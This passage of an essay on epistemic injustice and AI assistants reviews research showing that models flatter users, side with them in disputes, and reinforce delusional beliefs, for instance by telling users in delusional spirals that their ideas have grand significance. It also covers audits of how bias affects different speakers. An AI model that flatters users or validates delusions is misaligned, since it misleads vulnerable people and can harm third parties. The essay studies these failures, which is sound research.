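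Programs built on a model made for Bengali were generally less biased than those built on a multilingual one. Das and colleagues found no significant link between the biases and the backgrounds of the datasets' developers, which is some evidence against the idea that a homogeneous group of developers passes on its worldview. But there were only 19 datasets, and most of the developers were Muslim men from Bangladesh, so a link would have been hard to detect.

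## What happens when the speaker is wrong

In most of those experiments the speaker had told the truth or asked a fair question, so a worse answer was clearly a fault. But real users are often mistaken. A man may be sure that his sister alone caused a family quarrel, or that his neighbours are sending him signals through the water pipes. An assistant that agreed would let him down, and might hurt the sister or the neighbours too. Research on sycophancy measures this kind of failure, which limits how far anyone can reasonably ask an assistant to believe what users say.

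### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. Part of the study used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

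Forum readers are no authority on ethics, but they had only the author's account to go on. They generally accepted the facts in it and condemned the author anyway. The models' mistake may therefore have been drawing too kind a conclusion from those facts, rather than believing the account too readily. An assistant could correct that mistake without doubting anything the user said had happened.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. In the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, a neutral,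 machine-like tone didn't weaken the effect, and neither did telling participants that an AI had written the reply. The experiments recorded only what people said they would do, and some may have apologised later.

In *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for what they call social sycophancy, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people answered the same requests for advice. The models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies (humans 22%), avoided giving direct guidance in 84% (humans 21%) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (humans 60%).

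To check that the models weren't just applying unusual values, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. In 48% of the pairs, the models told both parties that they had done nothing wrong. Some of these verdicts may come from believing users too readily, since each narrator presumably tells the story in their own favour and a listener who trusted both accounts would clear both parties.

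When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant never hears from the other person. In *Credibility Excess and the Social Imaginary in Cases of Sexual Assault*, Yap (2017) argues that we should look at the excess credibility many perpetrators receive as well as the deficit their victims suffer. If a man asks an assistant whether his ex-partner is exaggerating, it could make the same mistake by giving him too much credibility and his ex-partner too little.

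Two later papers argue that benchmarks like ELEPHANT confuse warmth with flattery. *FIGS* (2026) tested replies written to score as low as possible for validation, indirectness and framing. These cold replies passed ELEPHANT's scorers, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user the validation the situation warranted. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply moves towards it, and the reply loses epistemic integrity as a result. Telling an exhausted carer that she must be worn out would not be sycophantic under that definition, because it does not make the reply less honest.

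### Where the flattery comes from

The usual explanation for AI sycophancy is training on human approval, because raters who can't check a user's account may prefer the reply that takes the user's side. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that the preference datasets developers use in training reward socially sycophantic replies.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, developers train a model to imitate example replies. After that earlier stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, on all three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by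 4.2 percentage points on average.

Tülu 3 scored 47.5% on ELEPHANT after pretraining, 74.5% after imitating example replies and 73.7% after preference training. The copies that had only been pretrained did worst on a benchmark that measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects.

Human approval may still have influenced the example replies indirectly, because more advanced models wrote many of them, and developers had trained those models on preferences. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three model families, the preferred replies tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. So raters do seem to encourage sycophancy, as in the usual account, but most of the sycophancy in these models was already there. If larger models are similar, a developer who only changes the rating instructions will leave most of it in place. It would also be harder to blame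 sycophancy on what users like, since developers choose the examples.

### How far current models follow the user

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how much a model's stated confidence in a claim moves with the user's. They wrote 349 claims about the world and had other models generate 32 prompts for each, some sceptical and some credulous. AI judges then estimated the confidence $v$ that each prompt expressed in the claim and the confidence $c$ that the reply expressed. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

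$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \,\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The score is the average $\beta$ multiplied by 100, so zero means replies don't follow the user at all. Suppose a model with a score of 28 is 40% confident in a claim when answering a user who gives the claim a 20% chance. With a user who gives it an 80% chance, the model will be about 60% confident.

Botas and colleagues scored models separately for conversation, where the user wants an answer, and for instructions, where the user sets a task that takes the claim for granted. These are the results for six leading models of August 2026:

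| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models in the study scored higher on instructions. Going along with an instruction is often fine, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so the researchers kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. In one task, the user wanted a sign that overstated a health claim. Grok 4.6 wrote it with the inflated number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected the number. The models' ranking was stable, but the size of their scores depended on which AI judge was used, particularly for instructions.

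These scores don't measure how a model treats testimony. Botas and colleagues chose claims on which users were very unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and they removed prompts that contained new evidence. That was the right choice for measuring flattery, because a user's confidence alone was then no reason for the model to change its answer. But Grace's account of her night shifts is new evidence, and an assistant that ignored it could still score zero. The researchers warn that an unreasonably rigid model could do well.

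Benchmark results may also not reflect what ordinary users see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the replies users get through a chat app with those researchers get from the same model through its programming interface, and reports that social sycophancy differs between the two.

### Whether too much credit can wrong the person who gets it

Testimonial injustice involves a credibility deficit, while flattery looks like a credibility excess. Fricker thinks an excess is usually an advantage and seldom wrongs the person who receives it. She imagines a professor who gives a draft to a junior colleague before a conference. He admires her too much to criticise it properly, so she presents it with its faults. He has let her down without insulting her as a knower. An assistant that praises a weak business plan lets its user down in much the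 same way.

Fricker allows one case in which receiving too much credibility amounts to a testimonial injustice. She imagines a man who grows up in a ruling elite where everybody overrates his opinions, until he is dogmatic and cannot take criticism. She thinks he has probably suffered a testimonial injustice, although no single compliment was one. She called the example "semi-fanciful", but it is more realistic now that people can spend hours a day with an assistant that agrees with them. One difference is that people overrated the man because of social prejudice in favour of his class, whereas an assistant may flatter anybody.

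Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, argues that giving someone too much credibility even once can wrong them. In one example, high-school students stuck on an algebra problem ask an Asian American student at a nearby table because they have heard that Asian Americans are good at maths. They credit the student with knowledge only because of a stereotype, and any other Asian American would have done just as well. In what Davis calls compulsory representation, members of marginalised groups are heard only as representatives of their group. In another example, a Latina professor said that colleagues always turned to her for statements about Latinos and otherwise ignored her research.

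An assistant would show the credibility excess Davis describes if it learned that a user was Ghanaian and began treating her as an expert on Akan religion. Davis does not recommend correcting this excess by believing such speakers less, since that would expose them to the more familiar credibility deficit.

Ordinary sycophancy involves no stereotype, so it isn't a testimonial injustice on Davis's account either. But it also treats the speaker as interchangeable, which is what Davis objects to. A model that tells each person in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong would have agreed with whoever was typing, so its agreement depends very little on what this user knows or has thought through. This seems a real failure to treat her as a knower, and she is unlikely to notice it because she sees only her own conversation.

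Flattery does not always involve a credibility excess. A courtier who praises the king's poem may privately think it dreadful, in which case he has given the king's judgment no extra credibility. One way to check whether an assistant is just following the user's opinion is to ask the same question in a new conversation without that opinion. If the assistant returns to its earlier answer, it had no better reason for agreeing than the user's stance.

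### Acknowledging a belief without sharing it

Suppose a user writes that she believes people use only a tenth of their brains, and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, because the question is about what she believes, not whether it is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that models tend to treat such statements as errors to correct. Their later paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising a user's stated belief fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

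In the 2024 results on the *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard, models were right 80.7% of the time about a third person's belief but 54.4% of the time about the user's own. Justified doubt about the user's word can't explain the gap, since nobody is better placed than the user to say what she believes. Perhaps the models had learned to correct users' mistakes but not those of people outside the conversation.

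The questions are also unusual, because people rarely ask a chatbot what they themselves believe, so a model might reasonably treat them as questions about whether the claim is true. Responding this way to an ordinary request would do more harm. If a mother asks for help writing a letter to a nurse about why a vaccine frightens her, and the assistant can only argue with the fear, she doesn't get the help she asked for.

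Acknowledging a belief is different from endorsing it, though the two are easily confused. Nature Asia correctly reported in its press release that models may not reliably acknowledge a user's incorrect beliefs. The science news service Scimex, in *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, reported that the models "failed to correct the false belief", which is almost the reverse of the problem. An assistant can tell the woman in one sentence that she does hold the belief and that it isn't true, so the study doesn't support the idea that respecting speakers means agreeing with them.

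### Delusional claims

Endorsement does the most damage when the belief is delusional. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages between chatbots and 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. It sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. Because the study included only people who reported such harm, it can't show how often these conversations happen or how far the chatbot caused the delusion. It remains unclear whether a chatbot can bring on psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability.

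Yang and colleagues list cases that led to lawsuits against OpenAI, including reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. *DelusionEval* (2026) adds that the US Congress held five hearings covering chatbots' risks to mental health, and that 42 states demanded safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs".

*DelusionEval* also tests whether more recent chatbots still behave this way. The researchers made 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had been through a delusional spiral, then checked current models' replies for 16 kinds of behaviour linked to such spirals. The models still showed such behaviour. In these histories, the chatbot has often already agreed with the user for many turns, so the test is better at measuring whether a new model can break out of a spiral than whether it would start one.

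In *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, the University of Exeter describes the philosopher Osler's explanation for why chatbots do this so effectively. Unlike a notebook, a chatbot does more than record a man's paranoid theory. It often takes his view of reality as the starting point for the conversation and then seems to share it, which gives him a kind of social confirmation, backed by the authority people grant to technology. On this account, accepting the user's framing is itself the danger. This limits the earlier complaint about assistants that override users' concepts, because there are some concepts an assistant should not adopt.

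The man being wrong doesn't mean an assistant should disregard what he says. In *Why agency is not compromised by delusional or conspiracy beliefs*, Bortolotti (2025), a philosopher of psychiatry, compares clinical delusions with conspiracy theories. Delusions usually come with distress and a diagnosis, while whole communities share conspiracy theories, but she argues that neither disqualifies someone as an agent. *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency*, her reply to critics of her book on delusions, describes them as responses to a person's epistemic and psychological needs. They have meaning and may contain "germs of truth" about the speaker. She also holds that people should give them up when better ways of engaging with the world become available to them.

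*Is it me or my delusion?* (2024) finds it unclear how a delusion could support someone's agency. This is a reasonable doubt about Bortolotti's stronger claim, but respecting the speaker doesn't depend on that claim. Even if a delusion only harmed a person, he could still report what he hears, how he sleeps and what frightens him.

Suppose the man who thinks his neighbours are signalling through the pipes adds that he hasn't slept for four nights. He has reported a noise, a lack of sleep, a fear and an explanation. The evidence is strongly against the explanation, but there is no particular reason to doubt the rest, and the lack of sleep is the most urgent thing in the message. An assistant should reject the explanation rather than congratulate him on noticing the pattern, but if it says only that neighbours can't do that, it ignores three claims that are probably true.

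A woman who writes that a man is following her home may be delusional or may have a stalker, and one message is seldom enough to tell which. The psychiatrists whom Kious and colleagues defend could interview a patient again and call the family. An assistant usually has only the woman's account, and if it has learned from cases like the 19 chat logs to doubt anyone who sounds paranoid, it will fail women who are being stalked.

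### Two separate failures

For any single statement, discounting and flattery are opposites, because an assistant can't give it both too little and too much belief. They would be two ends of one scale for the assistant as a whole only if a single setting governed how much it believed people. The studies suggest at least two. Write the assistant's confidence in a claim as

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + w \ln L + d\,s$$

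$L$ is the strength of the user's report as evidence, and $s$ is how sure the user sounds, both in log-odds. A fair hearer gives the evidence its full weight ($w = 1$) and ignores how sure the user sounds ($d = 0$). A hearer discounts the report when $w$ is below 1 and flatters the user when $d$ is above 0.

Nothing prevents one assistant from having both faults. Suppose $w$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.28. A user reports a symptom, and her report is strong enough to raise the assistant's confidence from 50% to 80%, but it rises only to about 60%. She is also 80% sure that a supplement works, on which the evidence is evenly balanced, and the assistant's confidence in that rises from 50% to about 60% as well. It now believes her too little about her own body and too much about the supplement. (The figures are invented, and the example ignores how sure she sounds about the symptom.)

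GPT-4o has shown both kinds of fault, although no study has fitted this equation to it. When a user admitted lying to a girlfriend about being broke, it replied that the user was not in the wrong. It also failed to acknowledge more than a third of users' false beliefs in the study by Suzgun and colleagues.

It is less certain whether a model discounts some kinds of user and flatters others. Claude 3 Opus condescended to less-educated users in the biography experiment, but the experiment did not measure whether it flattered educated ones. Researchers could test this directly by adding the same biographies before the Pander Score prompts.

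If the two failures are separate, reducing one won't necessarily reduce the other and may increase it. When Arnold and colleagues warned GPT-5.6 Luna that reports were not always accurate, it set aside more of them, and it still set aside reports from Black speakers far more often than those from white speakers. A developer who tries to reduce flattery by making a model more sceptical of users could get the same result, and the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark would improve.

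## Evidence from interviews, company audits and cases

Most of the experiments so far used messages that no real user had sent. They can show that a model treats two speakers differently, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, whether people notice, or what they do about it. To find out, researchers have interviewed users, companies have checked their own products for bias, and philosophers have examined particular chatbots.

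### Changing how one speaks

The oldest evidence of this kind comes from speech recognition. Leading systems made twice as many errors with words spoken by African Americans as with the same words spoken by white Americans, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*. Developers had probably trained these systems mostly on white Americans' English.

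Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied how speech recognition errors affect African American users and found that they change the way they speak so that the device will understand them. Halcyon Lawrence, a scholar of technical communication, likewise says in Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* that she can't negotiate with such devices "unless I adapt my language patterns".

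This resembles testimonial smothering, but a user who changes her accent to ask about the weather still asks her whole question. It becomes smothering when she leaves something out, for example when she stops dictating messages to her mother because the device gets the family's names wrong. People other than Black users also adapt. People often talk louder and more slowly to voice assistants, as AIP Publishing (2024) notes in announcing a study by Cohn, Mengesha and colleagues. This is unfair to those who have to change more than others and still get worse results.

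People often say in interviews how such errors made them feel, but interviews can't separate that effect from everything else in their lives, as an experiment can. In 2023 Kimi Wenzel and colleagues randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant that made either many errors or few. Black participants whose assistant made many errors were more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem than those whose assistant made few. White participants showed no such pattern. So the same errors can do more harm to people who have often been misunderstood, even if the assistant makes them equally often for everyone.

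These speech recognition errors are not disbelief, because a device that transcribes a sentence wrongly has not assessed whether it is true. The error rates also come from systems older than today's AI assistants. The finding about how people react still applies, and typed conversations could produce the same reaction.

### What disabled people object to

Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *I wouldn't say offensive but*, held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults. Each group asked a chatbot for stories, such as one about a person with disabilities doing their job, and discussed what it wrote. Participants rarely called the stories offensive or toxic. They objected to subtler stereotypes they knew from the media and their own lives, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others or who needs a non-disabled person to rescue them.

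These complaints are about how the chatbot portrayed disabled people, not how it responded to what they told it. That makes them closer to what Kay and colleagues call hermeneutical ignorance than to testimonial injustice.

The study is most useful for what it shows about measurement. Earlier researchers had typically asked people to rate text as toxic, hateful or insulting. In pilot sessions, Gadiraju and colleagues found that people called replies stereotyped more often than toxic or hateful, so they added a question about stereotypes to their survey. A company that counted only toxic replies would have missed most of what the participants minded about this chatbot.

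Later work on disability has mixed results. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared how AI systems and disabled people identify and explain ableism (prejudice against disabled people). The language models identified some of the prejudice, but their explanations contained wrong assumptions and came across as judgmental. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants compared GPT-4o's comments on ableist language with comments by trained members of the disability community, and agreed with both equally. The results may not conflict, because people can agree with an explanation and still find it condescending.

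### A chatbot that supplies concepts

LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan still face a lot of hostility online, although same-sex marriage has been legal there since 2019. For *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten of them, all in their early twenties. One woman had noticed her feelings for female classmates in primary school but had no word for those feelings until she found lesbian communities online. This may be a better example of a missing concept than Carmita Wood's story, because the woman herself reports that she lacked the vocabulary.

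An asexual participant had the concepts but had largely given up explaining them to strangers. The participant said that arguing online was like "giving them free lessons" that they didn't want, and that it attracted more abuse. This is close to testimonial smothering, but the audience was other people on social media, so the interviews are not evidence that AI assistants silence anyone.

Chen and colleagues saw a chatbot as part of the remedy. They designed Queerbot with help from eight LGBTQ+ people. It runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and looks up books, articles, community groups and other users' experiences that seem relevant to the conversation. Users decide whether to share their own experiences. Kay and colleagues had already suggested something very similar but did not report a trial of it.

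Eleven new participants tried Queerbot in five workshops. When one described an unpleasant encounter, Queerbot introduced the word "misogyny", which the participant found helpful for thinking further. Another was reassured to learn that someone had already taken the path he wanted to take. A third found its comfort "a little hollow compared to real people", and a fourth worried that someone still unsure of their identity couldn't be expected to check what a chatbot told them.

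So an assistant can supply a concept that a user welcomes. Each participant attended only one session, so the workshops can't show whether the benefit lasts, and because nobody tested Queerbot against another chatbot, they can't show whether an ordinary assistant would have done as well. The researchers also ran the sessions themselves, which may have made participants more polite.

### When institutions hear a symptom

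All interview research depends on taking people's accounts seriously. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that institutions often fail to do this when users describe what an AI system means to them. They treat the account as a sign that the user is dependent on the AI or mistakes it for a person, and may take any disagreement as further proof. Yet without an AI to talk to, some users, including some neurodivergent people, may not talk to anyone.

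In Fricker's terms, these institutions treat users as sources of information rather than informants. The complaint is fair, but some beliefs about chatbots are symptoms, judging by the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people in delusional spirals. Still, a user who wrongly believes that a chatbot loves her may be the best authority on whether she has anyone else to talk to.

### OpenAI's test with names

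Companies can examine millions of conversations that outsiders never see. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports on whether ChatGPT's replies depend on the user's name, which its memory feature often stores. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) gives the full method. The researchers took the first message from real chats, generated new replies under different names, and had GPT-4o judge whether the difference between two replies reflected a harmful stereotype. They didn't show GPT-4o which name went with which reply, because it labelled almost any difference harmful when it had that information.

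One user had asked for five simple projects for "ece". When the user's name was Anthony, ChatGPT took this to mean electrical and computer engineering 95% of the time. When it was Ashley, about half the replies were about early childhood education. Because replies also vary by chance, the score subtracts the pairs in which the stereotype runs backwards:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{pair fits the stereotype}) - P(\text{pair reverses it})$$

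If the grader counted every mismatched pair, this message would score about $0.5 \times 0.95 - 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.45$, or 45%.

The average across tasks was far lower, at around 0.1%, although older models reached about 1% in some areas. Requests to write a story had the highest rates. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the quality of replies in 100,000 real chats, and found no significant differences by the gender or race that a name suggested. This is good evidence that ChatGPT did not, on average, give people noticeably worse answers because of their names. But a low average doesn't rule out a few bad cases. It would still be 0.1% if one message in 450 had the same rate as the "ece" request and the rest had a rate of zero.

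The result for race is less certain than the result for gender. GPT-4o, which OpenAI used as the grader, matched human raters on the direction of a stereotype in 90% of gender comparisons. In comparisons with white users, it matched them 74% of the time for Black users, 68% for Asian users and only 42% for Hispanic users. OpenAI found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, but the grader may have been worse at recognising racial ones. Using Meta's largest model instead would not have solved the problem, because it matched human raters more often for Hispanic users (58%) but much less often for Black users (46%).

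GPT-4o also rated the reply to the female name as more layman-friendly in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Oversimplified replies can be condescending, but this gap is small, and human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about which replies used simpler language.

Names are also a limited signal. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Eloundou and colleagues also point out that groups differ in how they write and what they write about, which changing the name can't reveal. If they had replayed a message from Delia, the hospital cleaner, her spelling would have been the same under every name. OpenAI has made the test part of its standard evaluations, so it can track this one signal from model to model.

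### Measuring political bias

A year later, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) introduced a test that comes closer to measuring testimonial injustice. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic written from political perspectives that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the replies for five faults. One is "user invalidation", which means dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond disagreeing about facts, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes. A separate fault, "user escalation", means echoing and amplifying the user's political stance. The other three are stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

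OpenAI reports political bias scores of up to 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Invalidation and refusals were rare in all the models. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation. Strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect. In a sample of real traffic, fewer than 0.01% of replies showed any sign of political bias.

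That last figure covers all replies, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, and OpenAI attributes it partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If 1% of messages were slanted, 0.01% of all replies could be as much as 1% of replies to them. The definition also covers only dismissals in political or ideological terms, so it would miss an assistant that put scare quotes around "gaslighting" when a patient complained about her doctor.

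Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gave a model paired requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays defending Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two replies were equally deep, engaged and well supported. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
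|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that these prompts can noticeably change the result, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected a secondary figure, the share of replies in which Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views, from 28% to 35%. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

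As a check, Anthropic had other models grade some of the replies. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgment of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But graders can agree and all be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it, while Claude failed such pairs. Whether an evasive reply counted as fair treatment therefore depended on the grader, and a user with an unpopular view may get many replies like this.

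These tests measure how models handle requests for essays and opinions, so the user usually reports nothing that the model could believe or disbelieve. They also don't check whether an assistant keeps the user's terms. Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible, which makes sense in a summary of a tax debate. But "discrimination" can sound loaded, so an assistant that applied this rule too broadly could replace it with "uneven scheduling" in the complaint that Grace, the care worker, asked it to draft. That would remove her central claim without affecting the assistant's even-handedness score.

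### Companies that grade themselves

The companies had reasons to choose politics as a subject. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", and that his AI adviser accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. A good score on political balance could therefore help a company keep its customers, but the company has less to gain from finding out how its assistant treats people who spell poorly.

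This doesn't make the numbers false. Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions so anyone can rerun the test, and its own models came third and fourth. Outsiders can repeat the part of OpenAI's work that used public chats, but not the part that used private ones. The greater weakness is that each company decided what counted as a fault and then used an AI model, in most cases its own, to look for it.

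Outside reviewers help, but people may not trust them either. When Anthropic named three organisations that were reviewing how its models handle political conversations, Lucas (2026) objected in *AI Claims Political Neutrality* that all three had received significant funding from left-leaning sources. He also noted that one is a centre-right think tank and another had received centre-right grants. Anthropic replied that its partners' affiliations and funding span the political spectrum.

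Another approach is to let users judge whether a model is biased. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. This approach lets users, rather than the company, decide what counts as bias, but users can be wrong too. Someone who believes a false claim may think a correct reply is slanted. Majority judgments also do little to help a small group whose words most raters don't know.

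### Participatory injustice

The philosopher Christopher Hookway argued that epistemic injustice extends beyond testimony. In his example, a teacher answers a pupil's requests for information but ignores her when she asks a question meant to move the discussion forward. He may believe everything she tells him, yet he doesn't treat her as someone who could help work out the answer. Pozzi and De Proost (2025), in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, call this participatory injustice and argue that mental health chatbots are especially prone to it. A patient in therapy reports symptoms, but she also forms hypotheses about herself, tests them and may give up old beliefs, so a chatbot that only exchanges information with her leaves out much of what therapy involves.

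Pozzi and De Proost's main case is Karim, a chatbot that the American start-up X2AI launched in 2016 for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. Karim was a version of Tess, which supplemented human therapy in the United States, but refugees used Karim without professional supervision. X2AI tried Karim on only 60 people, mostly men and boys, although Lebanon had more than a million Syrian refugees. They argue that the company treated refugees as test subjects rather than contributors, and that Karim imposed Western ideas of therapy on people from a different background.

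The case clearly shows how a design can exclude people, but it is weak evidence that Karim's users suffered an injustice. Pozzi and De Proost present no conversations with Karim and no interviews with its users. They attribute the company's neglect to prejudice without showing that prejudice caused it, which Hummel objects to in this literature. The project also hired Syrians to correct Karim's Arabic, so it gave some weight to refugees' knowledge of their own language. Pozzi and De Proost also mention a clearer example of treating users as objects, in which the company Koko gave GPT-3-based emotional support to 4,000 people without asking their consent. Many of those people felt betrayed.

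Karim belongs to an older generation of chatbots. Current assistants can discuss a user's theory about herself at length, so they don't exclude her the way a fixed set of replies does. But they can still fail to engage with her theory. Suppose Delia notices that she feels dizzy only on days when she skips breakfast, and asks whether that could be the reason. If the assistant thanks her for the information and repeats the instructions on the label, it has accepted her report but ignored her hypothesis. A study that measured only whether the assistant believed her would miss this failure.

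An earlier commentary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2023), describes how such failures could build up over a course of treatment. A patient talks to a chatbot whose categories don't fit her experience. A clinician then reads the chatbot's assessment and trusts it more than what the patient says. Eventually the patient stops talking about what matters most, which could include thoughts of suicide.

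The sequence is hypothetical, and some steps have more support than others. Research on automation bias makes the clinician's misplaced trust plausible. The claim that chatbots can't handle experiences outside their built-in categories is much weaker for assistants that can discuss almost anything. The commentary contains no evidence that patients fall silent as a result, and De Proost and Pozzi point out that hardly anyone had tested these tools empirically.

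*The Gendered, Epistemic Injustices of Generative AI* (2025) uses three case studies of AI answers about leadership and the workplace. It argues that the answers reinforce gender stereotypes that lead to injustice offline, and that gaps in the data about women leave their experiences out of our shared knowledge. For example, a manager who relies on a stereotyped answer about what makes a good leader could pass over a qualified woman who never used the assistant. OpenAI's name test could not detect this harm because it measured only the effect of the user's own name. However, three chosen examples can't show how often assistants give such answers or how often anyone acts on them.

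### Why the results look so different

Interviews and case analyses describe serious harms, while the audits report rates of 0.1% or 0.01%. Both could be accurate. If an assistant dismisses the user in one reply out of every thousand, someone who gets ten replies a day would be dismissed about four times a year, often enough to remember and perhaps to change how she writes. But a focus-group study of 300 replies would have only a 26% chance of including even one dismissal.

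The methods also miss different people. Someone who has given up on an assistant leaves no conversation for a company to analyse, but a researcher can find her and ask why she stopped. A user who got a worse answer than her neighbour may have nothing to tell an interviewer, because she never saw the neighbour's answer, and only comparing the replies would reveal the difference. Even a user who notices a bad reply usually can't tell whether her accent caused it or everybody gets the same treatment.

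Suppose Grace tells an interviewer what happened after the assistant changed "discrimination" to "uneven scheduling". The interview would show how the change harmed her. A philosopher could explain how a preference for neutral language might have led to the change. The company could count how often its assistant makes such changes. It could also test whether her being Nigerian made a difference by replaying her message with only the speaker's background changed. But the company would first have to accept that dropping her word is a fault, and none of these audits counts it as one.

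## Commitments for the assistant's conduct in conversation

A company can count "uneven scheduling" as a fault only if it has first decided what the assistant should have written. The arguments and experiments so far support seven rules for an assistant's replies:

1. Give the same factual answer whoever is asking, unless who they are bears on the question.
2. Restate a claim in the user's own terms before judging it.
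3. When doubting a claim, give reasons about the claim and not about the kind of person who made it.
4. Treat users as authorities on what they experienced, but not automatically on what caused it.
5. Offer rival concepts without replacing the user's.
6. Ask before translating the user's words into official or neutral ones.
7. Change position when the user gives good reasons, but not when she merely insists.

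Most of these commitments are about distinguishing things that a careless reply conflates, and none requires an assistant to believe whatever users say. The distinctions are easiest to see in a single message.

### One complaint and three replies

Ruth, a retired school cook, writes that the ache in her thighs is real and that two doctors have fobbed her off. She says the atorvastatin she takes to lower her cholesterol caused the ache, and she asks what she should do.

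A dismissive assistant might reply, "Aches are common as we get older, and worrying about medication can make them feel worse. Your doctors know your history, so it's best to follow their advice. Statins are very safe." Each sentence is defensible on its own, but in giving this reply the assistant explains her pain away, sides with the doctors without asking what they did, and answers her point about the drug with a general claim about safety that doesn't mention muscles.

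A flattering reply might read: "You know your body better than anyone. Your doctors gaslit you, and atorvastatin is damaging your muscles. Stop taking it today." Here the assistant accepts all three claims as readily as it doubted them in the first reply. It also exaggerates her complaint about the doctors. If she follows the advice, she may lose the drug's protection against a heart attack.

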